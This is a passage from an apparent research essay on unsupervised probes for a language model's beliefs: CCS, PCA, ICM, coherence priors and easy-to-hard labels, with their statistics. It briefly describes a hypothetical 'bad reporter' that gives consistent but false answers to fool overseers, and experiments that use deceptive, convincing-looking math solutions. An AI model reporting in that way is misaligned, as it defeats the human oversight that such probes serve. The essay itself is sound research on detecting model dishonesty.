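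Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which discuss proposed solutions to the same problem, describe a bad reporter that could do something similar. It uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose one possible world that fits what people can observe, then answers as if that world were real. In the vault example, it might choose a world in which the thief gave up and went home. All its answers about the theft could then be false yet consistent with one another and with the video.

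A language model could likewise represent an idealised believer, with a real person's mistakes but none of their contradictions. Farquhar and colleagues argue that simulated beliefs would naturally meet new consistency conditions too. This seems less certain for ordinary people's beliefs, because representing their contradictions helps a model predict what they write. Representing a flat-earther who has resolved all of their contradictions would be of little help.

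Textbooks and encyclopedias are a more plausible source of idealised beliefs. Their editors remove contradictions, other authors rely on them, and representing their content would be useful to a model. Their claims would pass almost any consistency test and agree with the truth on nearly every question people can check. Richer constraints could therefore exclude the beliefs of a confused group but leave informed consensus as the main alternative to truth.

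Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility that a penalty on computation might favor honest answers, because a reporter may need a lot of computation to keep a false story consistent across an enormous number of possible situations. They also give an argument against this idea, but call that argument "very far from watertight". Such a penalty would hardly affect linear probes directly, because they do very little computation themselves and read what the language model has already computed.

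Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns another proposal, which is that only a few features behave like truth, so a researcher could list them all and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. They doubt that the list would be short. The researcher would also need to know how to recognize the right feature.

### How to recognize a model's own view

If a model has a single record of what it takes to be true, that record should differ measurably from its records of other people's beliefs. Stability across prompts may not be enough to tell them apart, because the models trained on Bob's mistakes apparently represented his answers even in prompts that mentioned only Alice. In the stories about mistaken characters, far more attention heads indicated the facts than indicated the character's beliefs, but that might only be because it's easier to read what happened in a story than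 to infer who knew about it.

How a model uses the record would be stronger evidence. One of Christiano and colleagues' informal signs that a model knows something is that part of its computation reliably tracks the fact and improves its predictions by doing so. To apply this to a language model, we need text that depends on the facts themselves, such as a computer program's output, rather than on people's beliefs, such as programmers' guesses about that output.

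Suppose most programmers misread a piece of code. A researcher could shift the activations along a candidate truth direction and ask the model to predict both the program's output and the programmers' guesses. If the direction represents what the model takes to be true, the predicted output should change more than the predicted guesses. If it represents common belief, the predicted guesses should change more. Steering experiments that only check whether the model's "true" or "false" answer changes cannot distinguish the two kinds of direction, because either could change the answer.

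The separation probably won't be perfect. A model may start from its own representation of the facts about the code when predicting what programmers think, just as Mistral's representation of the facts influenced its answers about characters' beliefs. The test would also need many questions that informed people get wrong but whose answers a program or proof checker can verify. Common misconceptions aren't enough, because a probe that follows expert opinion would get those right.

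A model may also have no beliefs of its own. *Language Models as Agent Models* attributes the beliefs in a text to the author the model infers. The helpful assistant might then be one more inferred author, which further training has made the default. Von Klinski and colleagues define lying relative to that assistant's beliefs, so their tests don't depend on whether the model has any other beliefs. But to predict a program's output well, a model has to compute what the program does, whichever author it is imitating. A researcher could look for a record of that result even in a model with no assistant persona.

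## What can tell the "true" side from the "false" side?

Even a probe that separates true statements from false ones without error doesn't show which group is the true one. CCS, PCA, clustering and the three-view calculation can't determine which it is, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout changes nothing they measure.

### Negation allows both answers

Let v(x) be 1 if a statement x is true and 0 if it is false. Negation consistency requires that

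v(not x) = 1 − v(x)

Now swap the labels by setting w(x) = 1 − v(x). Then

w(not x) = 1 − v(not x) = v(x) = 1 − w(x)

The swapped labels obey the same rule, so no number of negated statements can exclude them.

Reversing the signs of a linear probe's weights and constant always swaps its "true" and "false" sides. Every score s becomes −s, and since σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s), every probability p becomes 1 − p. This leaves the consistency loss and the symmetrised confidence loss unchanged, as in the proof of Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem.

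Some more complicated claims, such as "At least two of these three statements are true", have the same symmetry. If all three statements change their truth value, so does the claim. A test that used only negations and claims of this kind would therefore still allow the swap.

### What "and" adds

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell which side is true without labels. If a probe puts two statements on different sides, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" therefore gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. We can then look at where the probe puts the joined statements.

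Call the two sides A and B. The table shows where each joined statement should fall:

| Side of x | Side of y | "x and y" if A is true | "x or y" if A is true | "x and y" if B is true | "x or y" if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | A | A |
| A | B | B | A | A | B |
| B | A | B | A | A | B |
| B | B | B | B | B | B |

Only the two middle rows are informative. Suppose "Paris is in France" is on side A and "Paris is in Spain" is on side B. If "Paris is in France and Paris is in Spain" is also on side B, then B is the false side.

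The column for "and" when A is true is identical to the column for "or" when B is true. This is an instance of De Morgan's law, by which "not (x and y)" means the same as "(not x) or (not y)". In the earlier notation, v(x and y) is the smaller of v(x) and v(y), so

w(x and y) = 1 − min{v(x), v(y)} = max{w(x), w(y)}

Swapping the labels "true" and "false" turns "and" into "or". Someone who had them the wrong way round could keep every other judgment only if they also took "and" to mean "or". A researcher who knows what "and" means in English can therefore rule out the swap without knowing whether any particular statement is true.

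The simplest case joins a statement with its negation. "Paris is in France or Paris is not in France" is true wherever Paris is. But a model might detect such sentences by their repetition, so unrelated statements make a better test.

Burns and colleagues state one requirement, that the model can evaluate conjunctions. The same probe direction must also work for both conjunctions and single statements. The model's factual errors need not matter. If it wrongly treats "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, joining that claim to one it treats as false should still produce a conjunction it treats as false.

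Individual readings can also be quite unreliable, because together they have to settle only one yes-or-no question. If the probe has a 60% chance of putting each "and" statement on the correct side, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 pairs is correct about 98% of the time.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. An activation at the last token may mostly reflect the second half of the sentence, and the "and" statement would then fall on the side of whichever half comes last. Using both orders would at least expose this, since the votes would split evenly. The words "and" and "or" may also shift the score by themselves. Pairs from the same side can serve as a control, because "and" and "or" should give them the same truth value. Suppose the "or" version scores 0.5 higher than the "and" version for same-side pairs and 2.5 higher for mixed pairs. If the wording has the same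 effect in both cases, it accounts for 0.5 of the 2.5 and truth accounts for the other 2, so high scores mean "true".

Burns and colleagues describe the remedy as possible "in principle" but did not use it to orient the probes in their main results. Its requirements seem realistic for some models, since the Llama-3.1-8B probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* also worked on joined statements. But those probes learned their orientation from labels, and a label-free probe may follow a different direction.

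Even a perfect reading of "and" would only show which side of the probe's feature is which. If that feature is what a consistent believer accepts, the remedy will correctly separate accepted statements from rejected ones, whether or not the accepted ones are true.

### How evaluations choose the side

In practice, researchers use labels to decide which side is "true". For each test set, Burns and colleagues try both ways of labeling the probe's answers and report the higher accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues call this step "truth-disambiguation" and apply it to PCA and k-means as well as CCS. Canavan and colleagues choose the direction with the higher AUROC for their completely unsupervised probes, including those with random weights.

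Using labels to choose the "true" side is supervision, although it adds only one bit per choice. It also raises the score of a useless probe. Du Plessis and Sugiyama (2013), in *Clustering Unclustered Data*, evaluate methods that sort unlabeled data into two classes in the same way, and they acknowledge that this is somewhat optimistic. They calculate that random labels would have an expected error of 43.7% on 40 examples and 45.6% on 80, instead of 50%. The effect is small on the hundreds of questions in a typical CCS test.

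Choosing the side separately for each test set has a more serious effect, which is that it can hide a reversal between datasets. A probe that is right on 75% of one dataset and 25% of another would score 75% on both. Someone who used it on the second dataset without labels would be wrong three times out of four. Under this rule, good transfer between datasets shows that the probe separates the classes in both, but not that "true" is on the same side in both. The side did change between plain and negated statements in the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model Marks and Tegmark studied.

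The rule can even make a probe for popular belief look like a good probe for truth. Suppose a test consists of questions that invite misconceptions, and popular belief is wrong on 80% of them. The probe would be right on 20%, but its score would be 80% after the researcher picks the better labeling.

In the experiment where Alice misclassifies companies, Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by choosing the side using only other topics. A user with no labels for hard questions would similarly have to choose the side using questions with known answers and hope that it stays the same on the hard ones.

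### Statements that are certainly true

Classical work on topic models suggests candidates for these known examples. In a topic model, each document is a mixture of topics, and each topic is a set of word probabilities. But several sets of topics may explain the same documents equally well.

Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), in *Learning Topic Models*, resolve this with anchor words. An anchor word has a reasonable probability in one topic and practically none in the others, as "soccer" might for sports. Their condition, separability, requires every topic to have an anchor word with probability at least p in that topic. *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023) traces the condition to Donoho and Stodden (2003), who used it to make a related kind of matrix factorisation unique.

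An example with two topics shows how anchors help. The first document is 70% sports and 30% politics, and the second is 20% sports and 80% politics:

| Word | Probability in sports | Probability in politics | Frequency in document 1 | Frequency in document 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soccer | 0.10 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| vote | 0 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.040 |
| team | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.034 | 0.024 |

The frequency of "soccer" is proportional to the share of sports in each document. The frequencies of "team" are 0.4 times those of "soccer" plus 0.4 times those of "vote". The frequencies of every other word are likewise a weighted sum of those of the anchor words, with no negative weights. This lets an algorithm find the anchors from the documents alone, but it needs many more documents when the anchors are weak. In the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound, halving p multiplies the number of documents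 needed by 64.

The algorithm finds that "soccer" marks a topic, but a person supplies the name "sports" after seeing that anchor word. Anchor words therefore determine what the topics are and also help people name them.

Simple arithmetic can identify the true side of a truth probe. If the probe puts "7 is greater than 5" and similar statements on side A, then A is presumably the true side. But these statements are not anchors in the strict sense, which requires a word to belong to only one topic. "7 is greater than 5" is true, everybody believes it, textbooks agree with it, and a model is likely to say it. It can therefore identify the positive side for any of these four features, but it can't show which one the probe has found.

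An anchor that separates truth from popular belief must be a true statement that people don't believe. "The 40th prime number is 173" comes close, because few people have an opinion about it. But it also appears in printed tables of primes, so it cannot separate truth from what reference works contain. The model must also know that the statement is true, which makes suitable examples harder to find.

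Arora and colleagues' theorem would not apply directly to activations even with strict anchors. Its proof relies on word probabilities and topic shares never being negative, but the entries of an activation can be negative.

The easy-to-hard probe that Canavan and colleagues trained on labeled number comparisons comes close to testing whether certain truths can serve as anchors. The labeled comparisons determined both the probe's direction and which side counted as "true". Its AUROC on the shell commands was above 0.5 with both Llama models, so the "true" side for number comparisons was also the side of the correct answer in a very different task. But on LIAR the probe followed political leaning more than correctness, and choosing which side to call "true" can't fix that.

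Canavan and colleagues also tried adding more of Marks and Tegmark's simple datasets to the number comparisons. In preliminary experiments on mathematics problems with added cues, the combined data performed about as well as the comparisons alone. One possible reason is that the added statements are also both true and widely believed, so they rule out few of the rivals that the comparisons leave.

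They used the number comparisons in an ensemble too, where each direction's weight depends on its AUROC on the comparisons:

weight ∝ exp((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1)

A direction that ranks the comparisons perfectly gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that ranks them perfectly backwards, even though reversing the backward direction would make it equally good. This formula therefore discards useful directions unless they already have the right sign.

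### Two collections with different shares of truth

The other classical remedy needs no individual statement whose truth is known. Suppose that 80% of the statements in one collection are true and 30% in another, but nobody knows which ones. A probe accepts 76% of the statements in the first collection and 41% in the second. Let u be the share of true statements that it accepts and f the share of false ones. Then

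0.8u + 0.2f = 0.76

0.3u + 0.7f = 0.41

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.5(u − f) = 0.35, so u − f = 0.7. Substituting this back gives u = 0.9 and f = 0.2. Without using any labels, we have found that the probe would be right (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 85% of the time on a balanced test.

With only the first collection, we could not rule out that the probe accepts 70% of true statements and all false ones, since 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 is also 0.76. *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of both results. One unlabeled set is not enough to express a classifier's average loss, at least when the classes are separable. Two sets are enough if their shares of positive examples differ and the researcher knows both shares, as well as the share in the data on which the classifier will be used. The researcher can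 then estimate the loss from the two sets and train a classifier by minimising it.

The experiments used images and other standard classification data. On handwritten digits, the error was 2.3% with shares of 90% and 10%, 3.0% with 80% and 20%, and about 4.2% with 70% and 30%. Misstating the shares by up to 20% of their value barely changed these results.

Du Plessis and Sugiyama show what remains possible if the shares are unknown. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the shares of true statements in the two collections. At any point in activation space,

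density in collection 1 − density in collection 2 = (θ₁ − θ₂) × (density of true − density of false)

The sign of the left side therefore separates the classes, but we can't tell which class is which without knowing whether θ₁ is larger than θ₂. In *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision*, Wu, Xia and colleagues (2023) need to know only which of two sets has the larger share of positives. They provisionally label all the examples in that set positive and those in the other negative, then select the examples whose labels seem most reliable. They use these to estimate the shares and train the final classifier. The method also assumes, roughly, that neither class's distribution is a mixture containing the other's.

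Unlike low-density separation, this approach doesn't require each class to form a single cluster. In one of du Plessis and Sugiyama's datasets, the thyroid disease class includes patients with overactive glands and patients with underactive ones, which may mislead a clustering method. False statements may also fall into several groups.

The approach can select a feature as well as name its sides. Suppose popular belief is right about 75% of true statements and 75% of false ones in both collections. People then believe 65% of the first collection and 40% of the second. For a probe that follows popular belief, u − f is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which correctly gives an accuracy of 75%. A perfect probe for truth would get 100%. The three-view calculation could not distinguish these two probes.

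All of this requires the true statements to have the same distribution of activations in both collections, and the false statements to do so too. An encyclopedia and a site that spreads rumors have different shares of true statements, but they also differ in vocabulary, topics and tone. Suppose a feature of style appears in 70% of the first collection and 30% of the second, and is unrelated to truth within either. The equations give u − f = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and therefore an estimated accuracy of 90%. The method would rank a probe for this feature above the earlier probe, which really is 85% accurate.

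For a more extreme feature, found in 95% of the first collection and 5% of the second, the estimated accuracy would be 140%. The researcher could at least tell from this impossible value that something was wrong, but the moderate difference in style doesn't produce one.

Subtracting each collection's average activation would not solve the problem. The difference between the two averages is

(θ₁ − θ₂) × (average of true − average of false) + difference in style

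so the subtraction would remove the shift due to truth along with the shift due to style.

Two models answering the same multiple-choice questions in the same format would give more closely matched collections. If one model is known to be more accurate, its answers should contain a larger share of true statements. But the false answers in both collections must also be alike, and a stronger model may make different mistakes from a weaker one. More accurate models also share more of their errors, so the comparison could partly find what strong models tend to agree on.

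If the known shares come from people who check a sample from each collection and accept 80% of one and 30% of the other, they are the shares of statements that people believe. A probe that accepts exactly what people believe would then get a perfect score, u = 1 and f = 0, even if some of those beliefs are false.

Picking answers at random can set the share of true answers without depending on anyone's beliefs. If each question has five possible answers and exactly one is correct, a collection of randomly picked answers would be 20% true. For a second collection in the same format, a researcher could use a partial check, such as calculating the last digit, to exclude three wrong answers and pick randomly from the remaining two, so 50% would be true. But a probe that detected only whether an answer passes the check would accept 40% of the first collection and all of the second. Dividing this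 difference of 0.6 by the 0.3 difference in the share of true answers gives u − f = 2 and an estimated accuracy of 150%, so training would favor this probe over one that detects truth.

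## How much supervision do the classical results call for?

Deciding which of a probe's two sides means "true" takes one bit of information. One label may not supply that bit, because the probe can be wrong about the labeled question. If the probe separates true from false with 80% accuracy, one correct label points to the right side 80% of the time, and a majority of nine labels does so about 98% of the time. These figures assume that the probe already follows truth, and picking truth out from several features takes more supervision.

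### Choosing from a list of candidates

Suppose a researcher has K candidate features, one of which is truth. If each question splits the remaining candidates evenly between two answers, each correct label rules out half of them, so log₂ K labels are enough to identify truth. Eight candidates take three labels, 1,000 take ten, and a million take twenty.

Burns argued in 2022 that the list of truth-like features would be short. A language model often benefits from working out whether a statement is true and whether people would call it true, but it rarely benefits from working out what Bill Gates would say unless the prompt asks. Burns expected that one to three bits of information would usually be enough to pick out the model's own beliefs, and that even needing ten bits would not change the problem much.

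Farquhar and colleagues expect many more candidates, because a model may represent the beliefs of many people and groups. This matters little in the best case, where log₂ K labels are enough and a list a thousand times as long takes only ten more. But if each of 999 rivals is wrong about just one claim, and the claim is different for each, a label on one of these claims rules out only one rival. Ruling them all out then takes 999 labels instead of ten.

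Making the list is harder still. Burns suggested finding one probe with a low CCS loss, then repeatedly searching for another whose answers are uncorrelated with those already found. Roger's twenty orthogonal probes show that a new direction need not give new answers. If the search requires new answers, it may keep finding more probes, because a probe with enough dimensions can reach almost zero loss with nearly any labeling. Choosing among all 2ⁿ labelings of n questions takes log₂ 2ⁿ = n labels, so the researcher would have to label every question. The list is short only if something besides the loss, such as how the model uses each feature, rules out most labelings.

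Burns also proposed a way to supply the last bit without labels. On questions that only a superhuman model can answer, a feature for human opinion should give about 50%, while a feature for the model's own beliefs should be confident. But people are often confident about things they don't know, and a model's representation of their opinions should include that confidence. Probes have also given confident answers about invented cities and political values, where the model had no correct answer to give. So confidence on hard questions doesn't reliably identify the model's own view.

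### When one label is enough

Independent views leave only four possible labelings: the correct one, its swap, all true and all false. Labeling one statement "true" rules out the swap and all false, and knowing that some statements are false rules out all true. Balcan and Blum (2009) prove a result of this kind in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, where one labeled example is enough given enough unlabeled ones. Blum and Mitchell's original theorem requires a weak predictor instead of a labeled example.

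Clusters can also reduce the number of labels needed. If true and false statements form four clusters and no cluster mixes the two, one label from each cluster is enough to classify every statement, however many there are. If the clusters are equal in size and the statements to label are picked at random, it takes about eight labels on average to get at least one from each cluster. These labels show which of the seven ways to split the clusters into two groups is right, so there is no need to guess. But the method fails if a cluster contains both true statements and falsehoods that the model accepts.

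The classes can even overlap if we know the shape of each. Suppose half the statements are true, and the scores of true and false statements follow bell curves centered on 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The combined curve has a single peak at 0, so a search for a sparse region between the classes would fail. But someone who knows that the data are a mixture of two such curves can locate them from unlabeled scores and place the boundary at 0. They then need labels only to decide which curve is which. The chance of getting this wrong is 16% after one label, 2.3% after four and 0.13% after nine.

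Castelli and Cover proved in the 1990s that the error falls exponentially with the number of labels whenever the mixture is known. For language models, nobody knows the shapes of the two distributions. The distributions may also correspond to believed and disbelieved statements rather than true and false ones, in which case a few labels will be enough to attach the names "true" and "false" to the wrong feature with high confidence.

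Without such assumptions, unlabeled data help much less. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, cite a 2008 result by Ben-David and colleagues that unlabeled data reduce the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor in the worst case. They add that this factor depends on the dimension of the data and can be large. So unlabeled activations can still help, but any larger reduction has to come from an assumption about how truth relates to the activations.

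### Labels where the candidates disagree

Truth and popular belief are the pair of candidates that matters most. Suppose that they agree on 95% of questions, and that a researcher labels n random questions correctly. All the labels fit both candidates with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of including at least one question that separates them is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This first exceeds 95% at n = 59. The closer the two candidates are, the more labels it takes:

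| Questions on which truth and belief agree | Random correct labels needed for a 95% chance of separating them |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A researcher who could pick a question on which the candidates disagree would need just one label, as long as it was correct.

Random mistakes in the labels raise these numbers but don't change the outcome. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, the majority of labels on 15 separating questions still favors truth 95% of the time. At 95% agreement, a random sample needs about 300 questions to include 15 of these. Blanchard and colleagues prove that learning from such labels is possible even if the error rates are unknown, provided that the labels are mostly right on average and neither class's distribution contains the other's as a component. Their theorem covers only random errors, not errors that depend on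 the example.

Shared misconceptions are errors of the other kind. Compare two groups of labelers, again with truth and belief agreeing on 95% of questions. The first group makes random mistakes on 30% of all questions. The second makes no mistakes where truth and belief agree, but follows popular belief on 60% of the remaining questions:

| | Random mistakes | Shared misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
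| Accuracy of the labels | 70% | 97% |
| Labels that fit truth | 70% | 97% |
| Labels that fit popular belief | 68% | 98% |
| Candidate that fits better | Truth | Belief |

With labels from the group that is right 97% of the time, the researcher chooses the wrong candidate, and more labels would only make that choice more certain. If the labelers share the popular belief completely, their labels match it on every question, so no number of labels can give the researcher a reason to choose truth over it.

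The number of labels matters less than their reliability on the few questions where the candidate probes differ. This suggests labeling only a sample of those questions. If two probes agree on 95% of 10,000 unlabeled questions, they disagree on 500. A researcher could pick ten of those and do whatever work is needed to establish each answer, such as running a program, checking a proof or doing an experiment. This won't work if nobody can check any of the 500.

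### Internal coherence maximisation

If labels are this important, it's surprising that some methods seem to do without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces the most successful one, internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It reads a model's outputs instead of its activations, and looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. Its score for a set of labels is

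score = α × Σ log P(labelᵢ | exampleᵢ, all other labeled examples) − inconsistencies

To compute the sum, ICM puts all but one of the labeled examples in the prompt, records the probability the model gives the remaining label, and repeats this for every example. The last term counts contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same math problem as correct. The constant α starts at 50.

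ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. If the score rises, ICM keeps the change. To help correct early mistakes, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less and less often. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

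Logical consistency contributes little to the score. If the logarithms are natural, a fall in one label's probability from 0.90 to 0.86 lowers the score by 2.3, while a contradictory pair lowers it by only 2. ICM needs a separate repair step because maximising the score still leaves many contradictions. On TruthfulQA, removing the consistency rules made the results only moderately worse. But on Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, ICM without the rules almost always gave every example the same label.

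The researchers then used the labels to train or prompt Llama models. The table compares the resulting accuracies with those from correct labels (for Alpaca, the labels of individual people) and from labels by GPT-4o:

| Task | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
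| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

People scored only about 60% on the blog posts, so ICM's labels can be better than human ones. The researchers also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses for training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained on human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

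The result on TruthfulQA is some evidence against the worry that the labels follow popular belief, since labels that followed common misconceptions should have scored badly. But labels that followed informed opinion would have scored about as well as labels that followed the truth.

ICM can only find a concept that the model already associates with the task. To show this, the researchers generated pairs of poems in which only one mentions the word "sun", and counted that one as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM inevitably did no better than chance, because neither the prompt nor the unlabeled poems revealed the preference for "sun". A few labels could have revealed it. If ordinary judgments of quality favor the sun poem half the time, five random labels have a 97% chance of including at least one that contradicts those judgments.

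### Hidden help

ICM gets the one bit of supervision that CCS lacks from the meanings of its labels. Its prompts end with "I think this Claim is", and its labels are the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model learned from its training text. The model is more likely to call "honesty is more harmless than lying" true than false, so swapping the labels changes the score.

The consistency rules may also have revealed some of the correct labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the TruthfulQA rule shows which answers to a question share the same correct label. If all six answers to a question are false, the rule allows only "all true" and "all false". This reduces 64 possible labelings to two, which provides five bits of information about the correct labels. If the model correctly labels one answer false, the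 rule determines the other five labels. Shrivastava and colleagues say this might account for some of ICM's performance.

They also found that much simpler methods come close to ICM. Putting four examples with random labels in the prompt raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. Random labels can't teach a model which answers are true, but the examples still show it what the task looks like, which may be much of what it lacks. On GSM8K, accuracy reached at most about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with correct ones. Feeding the model's own predictions back as labels for a second or third round closed most of that gap.

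These successes partly reflect a low standard. ICM matched correct labels when both used at most 2,560 training examples. Shrivastava and colleagues used over ten times as many on GSM8K and Alpaca. With the larger sets, training on correct labels gained about 10 points, while the simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing or fell to between 50 and 55%. They did not test ICM on the larger sets. They also found that ICM's published prompts end with a stray space, which makes Llama models likely to predict a number next. This may have lowered the scores of both ICM and the methods it was compared with.

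Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labeled all 256 examples. They report that other researchers had similar problems. A user would need labels to notice the drop and stop at the peak instead.

Choosing settings can also hide supervision. Canavan and colleagues probe the layer where CCS does best on the original GSM8K questions, and finding that layer requires labels. Picking the best of 32 layers and the better of two labelings means choosing among 64 options, which can take up to six bits of information from the labels. Even if the probes were useless and their answers independent, the best of the 64 options would score about 56% on 400 balanced questions.

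Applying ICM's idea to activations doesn't produce a similar improvement. Shrivastava and colleagues trained a probe for mutual predictability, and it did about as well as CCS on a few ordinary datasets. They explain that for probes, mutual predictability amounts to keeping the two classes far apart, which the confidence loss in CCS already encourages. This suggests that ICM's advantage comes mainly from what the model does with a prompt full of examples, not from a better criterion for truth.

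### How much does pretraining supply?

Qiu and colleagues give a theoretical account of where the remaining supervision comes from, writing that "the supervised signal is already embedded in the pretrained prior." A prior is a set of probabilities assigned before seeing any labels for the task. Here it comes from the language model, which has learned from a large amount of human text that certain answers tend to go together.

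They define the coherence of a set of answers as

coherence = Σ log₂ P(answerₙ | answers 1 to n − 1)

Coherence is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole set of answers. ICM's score is similar, but each answer's probability depends on all the others, not just the earlier ones. Reversing the sign of coherence gives the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's probabilities. If the model assigns each of 1,000 correct answers a probability of 0.93, given the earlier ones, the correct labeling takes about 100 bits. Without a model, it would take 1,000 bits, one for each yes-or-no question.

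A cheap labeling needs fewer labels to confirm it, because few others are equally cheap. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a method that balances how well a labeling fits N random correct labels against how many bits it costs. If the correct labeling costs C bits, then with probability 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(4C + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

For C = 100 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 400 + 2.9 + 8.6 = 411.5. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires the square root to be at most 0.1, so N must be at least about 41,150. With fewer than 412 labels, the formula gives no guarantee.

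This can't be the number of labels the task needs, because it is 41 times the number of questions in the example. Even if the model assigned probability 1 to the correct labeling from the start, so that C was zero, the formula would still give about 1,150 labels.

A simpler argument gives a much lower number. At most 2¹⁰⁰ labelings can cost 100 bits or less, because each has a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and all the probabilities add up to 1. A labeling that is wrong on more than 10% of questions fits N random correct labels with a probability below 0.9ᴺ. The chance that any such labeling both costs at most 100 bits and fits all the labels is therefore below

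2¹⁰⁰ × 0.9ᴺ

This bound is less than 5% once N reaches 687. So any labeling that can be described in at most 100 bits and fits 687 random correct labels is, with 95% confidence, at least 90% accurate. The 687 is also a worst-case number. With 1,000 questions, it means labeling more than two thirds of them. But if the model's probabilities allowed 10,000 correct answers to be described in 100 bits, 687 labels would give the same guarantee for all 10,000.

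Qiu and colleagues also prove that the best prior for their worst-case guarantee is the one closest to the process that generated the data. They take this as an argument for using a pretrained model. But they caution that the method with the highest lower bound on accuracy may not be the best in practice, and they did not compare theirs directly with other ways of penalising complicated answers.

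A prior can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but it can also favour the wrong answers. Here the prior comes from human text, in which popular belief may well be more predictable than truth. Suppose that, under this prior, the correct answers to a set of questions take 100 bits to encode and the popular ones take 60. A method that only maximises coherence will select the popular answers. If labels are modelled as 90% reliable, each correct label on a question where the two differ shifts the balance towards the correct answers by log₂(0.9/0.1) = 3.2 bits, so 13 such labels overcome the 40-bit advantage. If the answers differ on 5% of questions, it takes about 260 random labels to include 13 of them.

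In one of their experiments, coherence did favor correct answers. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and others meant to be wrong but convincing. A very small model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read each solution on its own. But honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable than deceptive ones did. Mathematics is a favorable case because different mistakes rarely fit together, whereas popular misconceptions may support one another.

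In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems based on its other answers. Average accuracy across 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires labels.

### From easy questions to hard ones

In easy-to-hard generalisation, the supervision comes from easy questions, which have reliable labels. This works only if the direction that separates true from false on the easy questions also does so on the hard ones.

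The experiments with "Alice" and "Bob" are fairly encouraging. Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained on the easiest quarter of the questions did only slightly worse on the hardest quarter than probes trained on all levels of difficulty. In the harder test, where the prompt also changed to "Bob", the best probe recovered 75% of the gap on average, but results varied widely by subject, from 88% for multiplication to 49% for subtraction and 40% for science exam questions.

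CCS and PCA did better when trained only on Alice's easy questions than when trained on all the questions. Restricting the training set to questions a model is known to answer correctly is a form of supervision, even if the method isn't given the labels.

People could still check the answers to the hard questions in these experiments. For addition, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number, and a calculator can add large numbers as reliably as small ones. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they had to choose questions with known answers because they could not have measured accuracy otherwise. The easy and hard questions also came from the same dataset. When Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on number comparisons and used it on quite different tasks, the results varied much more.

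Easy labels also can't rule out a rival, such as informed opinion, that agrees with truth on every question people can label. Training on easy questions will then find truth only if the model's activations or the training method happen to favor it.

### Mixing easy labels with CCS

Labels on easy questions and unlabeled hard questions might make up for each other's weaknesses. CCS finds features that are strong in the hard questions, but some of those features have nothing to do with truth, and easy labels can exclude some of the unrelated ones. Canavan and colleagues combined the two by training a single probe to minimize a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on labeled number comparisons.

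A small example shows why this may not be enough. Suppose the hard questions are political claims, and that the probe's score for a claim is

score = 2t + 3p

where t is +1 for true and −1 for false claims, and p is +1 for left-wing and −1 for right-wing ones. The second term is larger, so the sign of the score always matches the political side. But number comparisons have no political side, so p is zero for them and the score is 2t, which classifies every comparison correctly. The probe can therefore have a low loss on both datasets while following politics on the questions that matter.

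Labeled data can rule out this probe only if p varies in that data. A researcher who suspected the problem could add settled factual claims that favor the left and the right, with half the claims on each side true and half false. The probe would then be wrong on half of the added claims. This takes only a few more labels, but the researcher has to think of this rival first.

Combined methods were sometimes less affected by misleading features than the methods they were built from, but none was reliably so. On the shell commands, when at least 99% of the training examples were safe, every combined method did worse with the 70-billion-parameter model than the probe trained on number comparisons alone. Adding unlabeled task data made the results worse, probably because the data contained almost no unsafe commands.

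### Combining many probes

Another approach is to use many probes at once. Canavan and colleagues built some ensembles from PCA directions and others from random directions. Some ensembles resisted misleading features better than single probes, but they also had failures. For example, an ensemble of PCA directions weighted by easy labels ranked mathematics solutions less well than some other methods when the solutions were mixed with political claims.

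Shared errors limit what voting can achieve. If the errors of N probes have equal variances and a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging the probes reduces the variance of the error to a fraction

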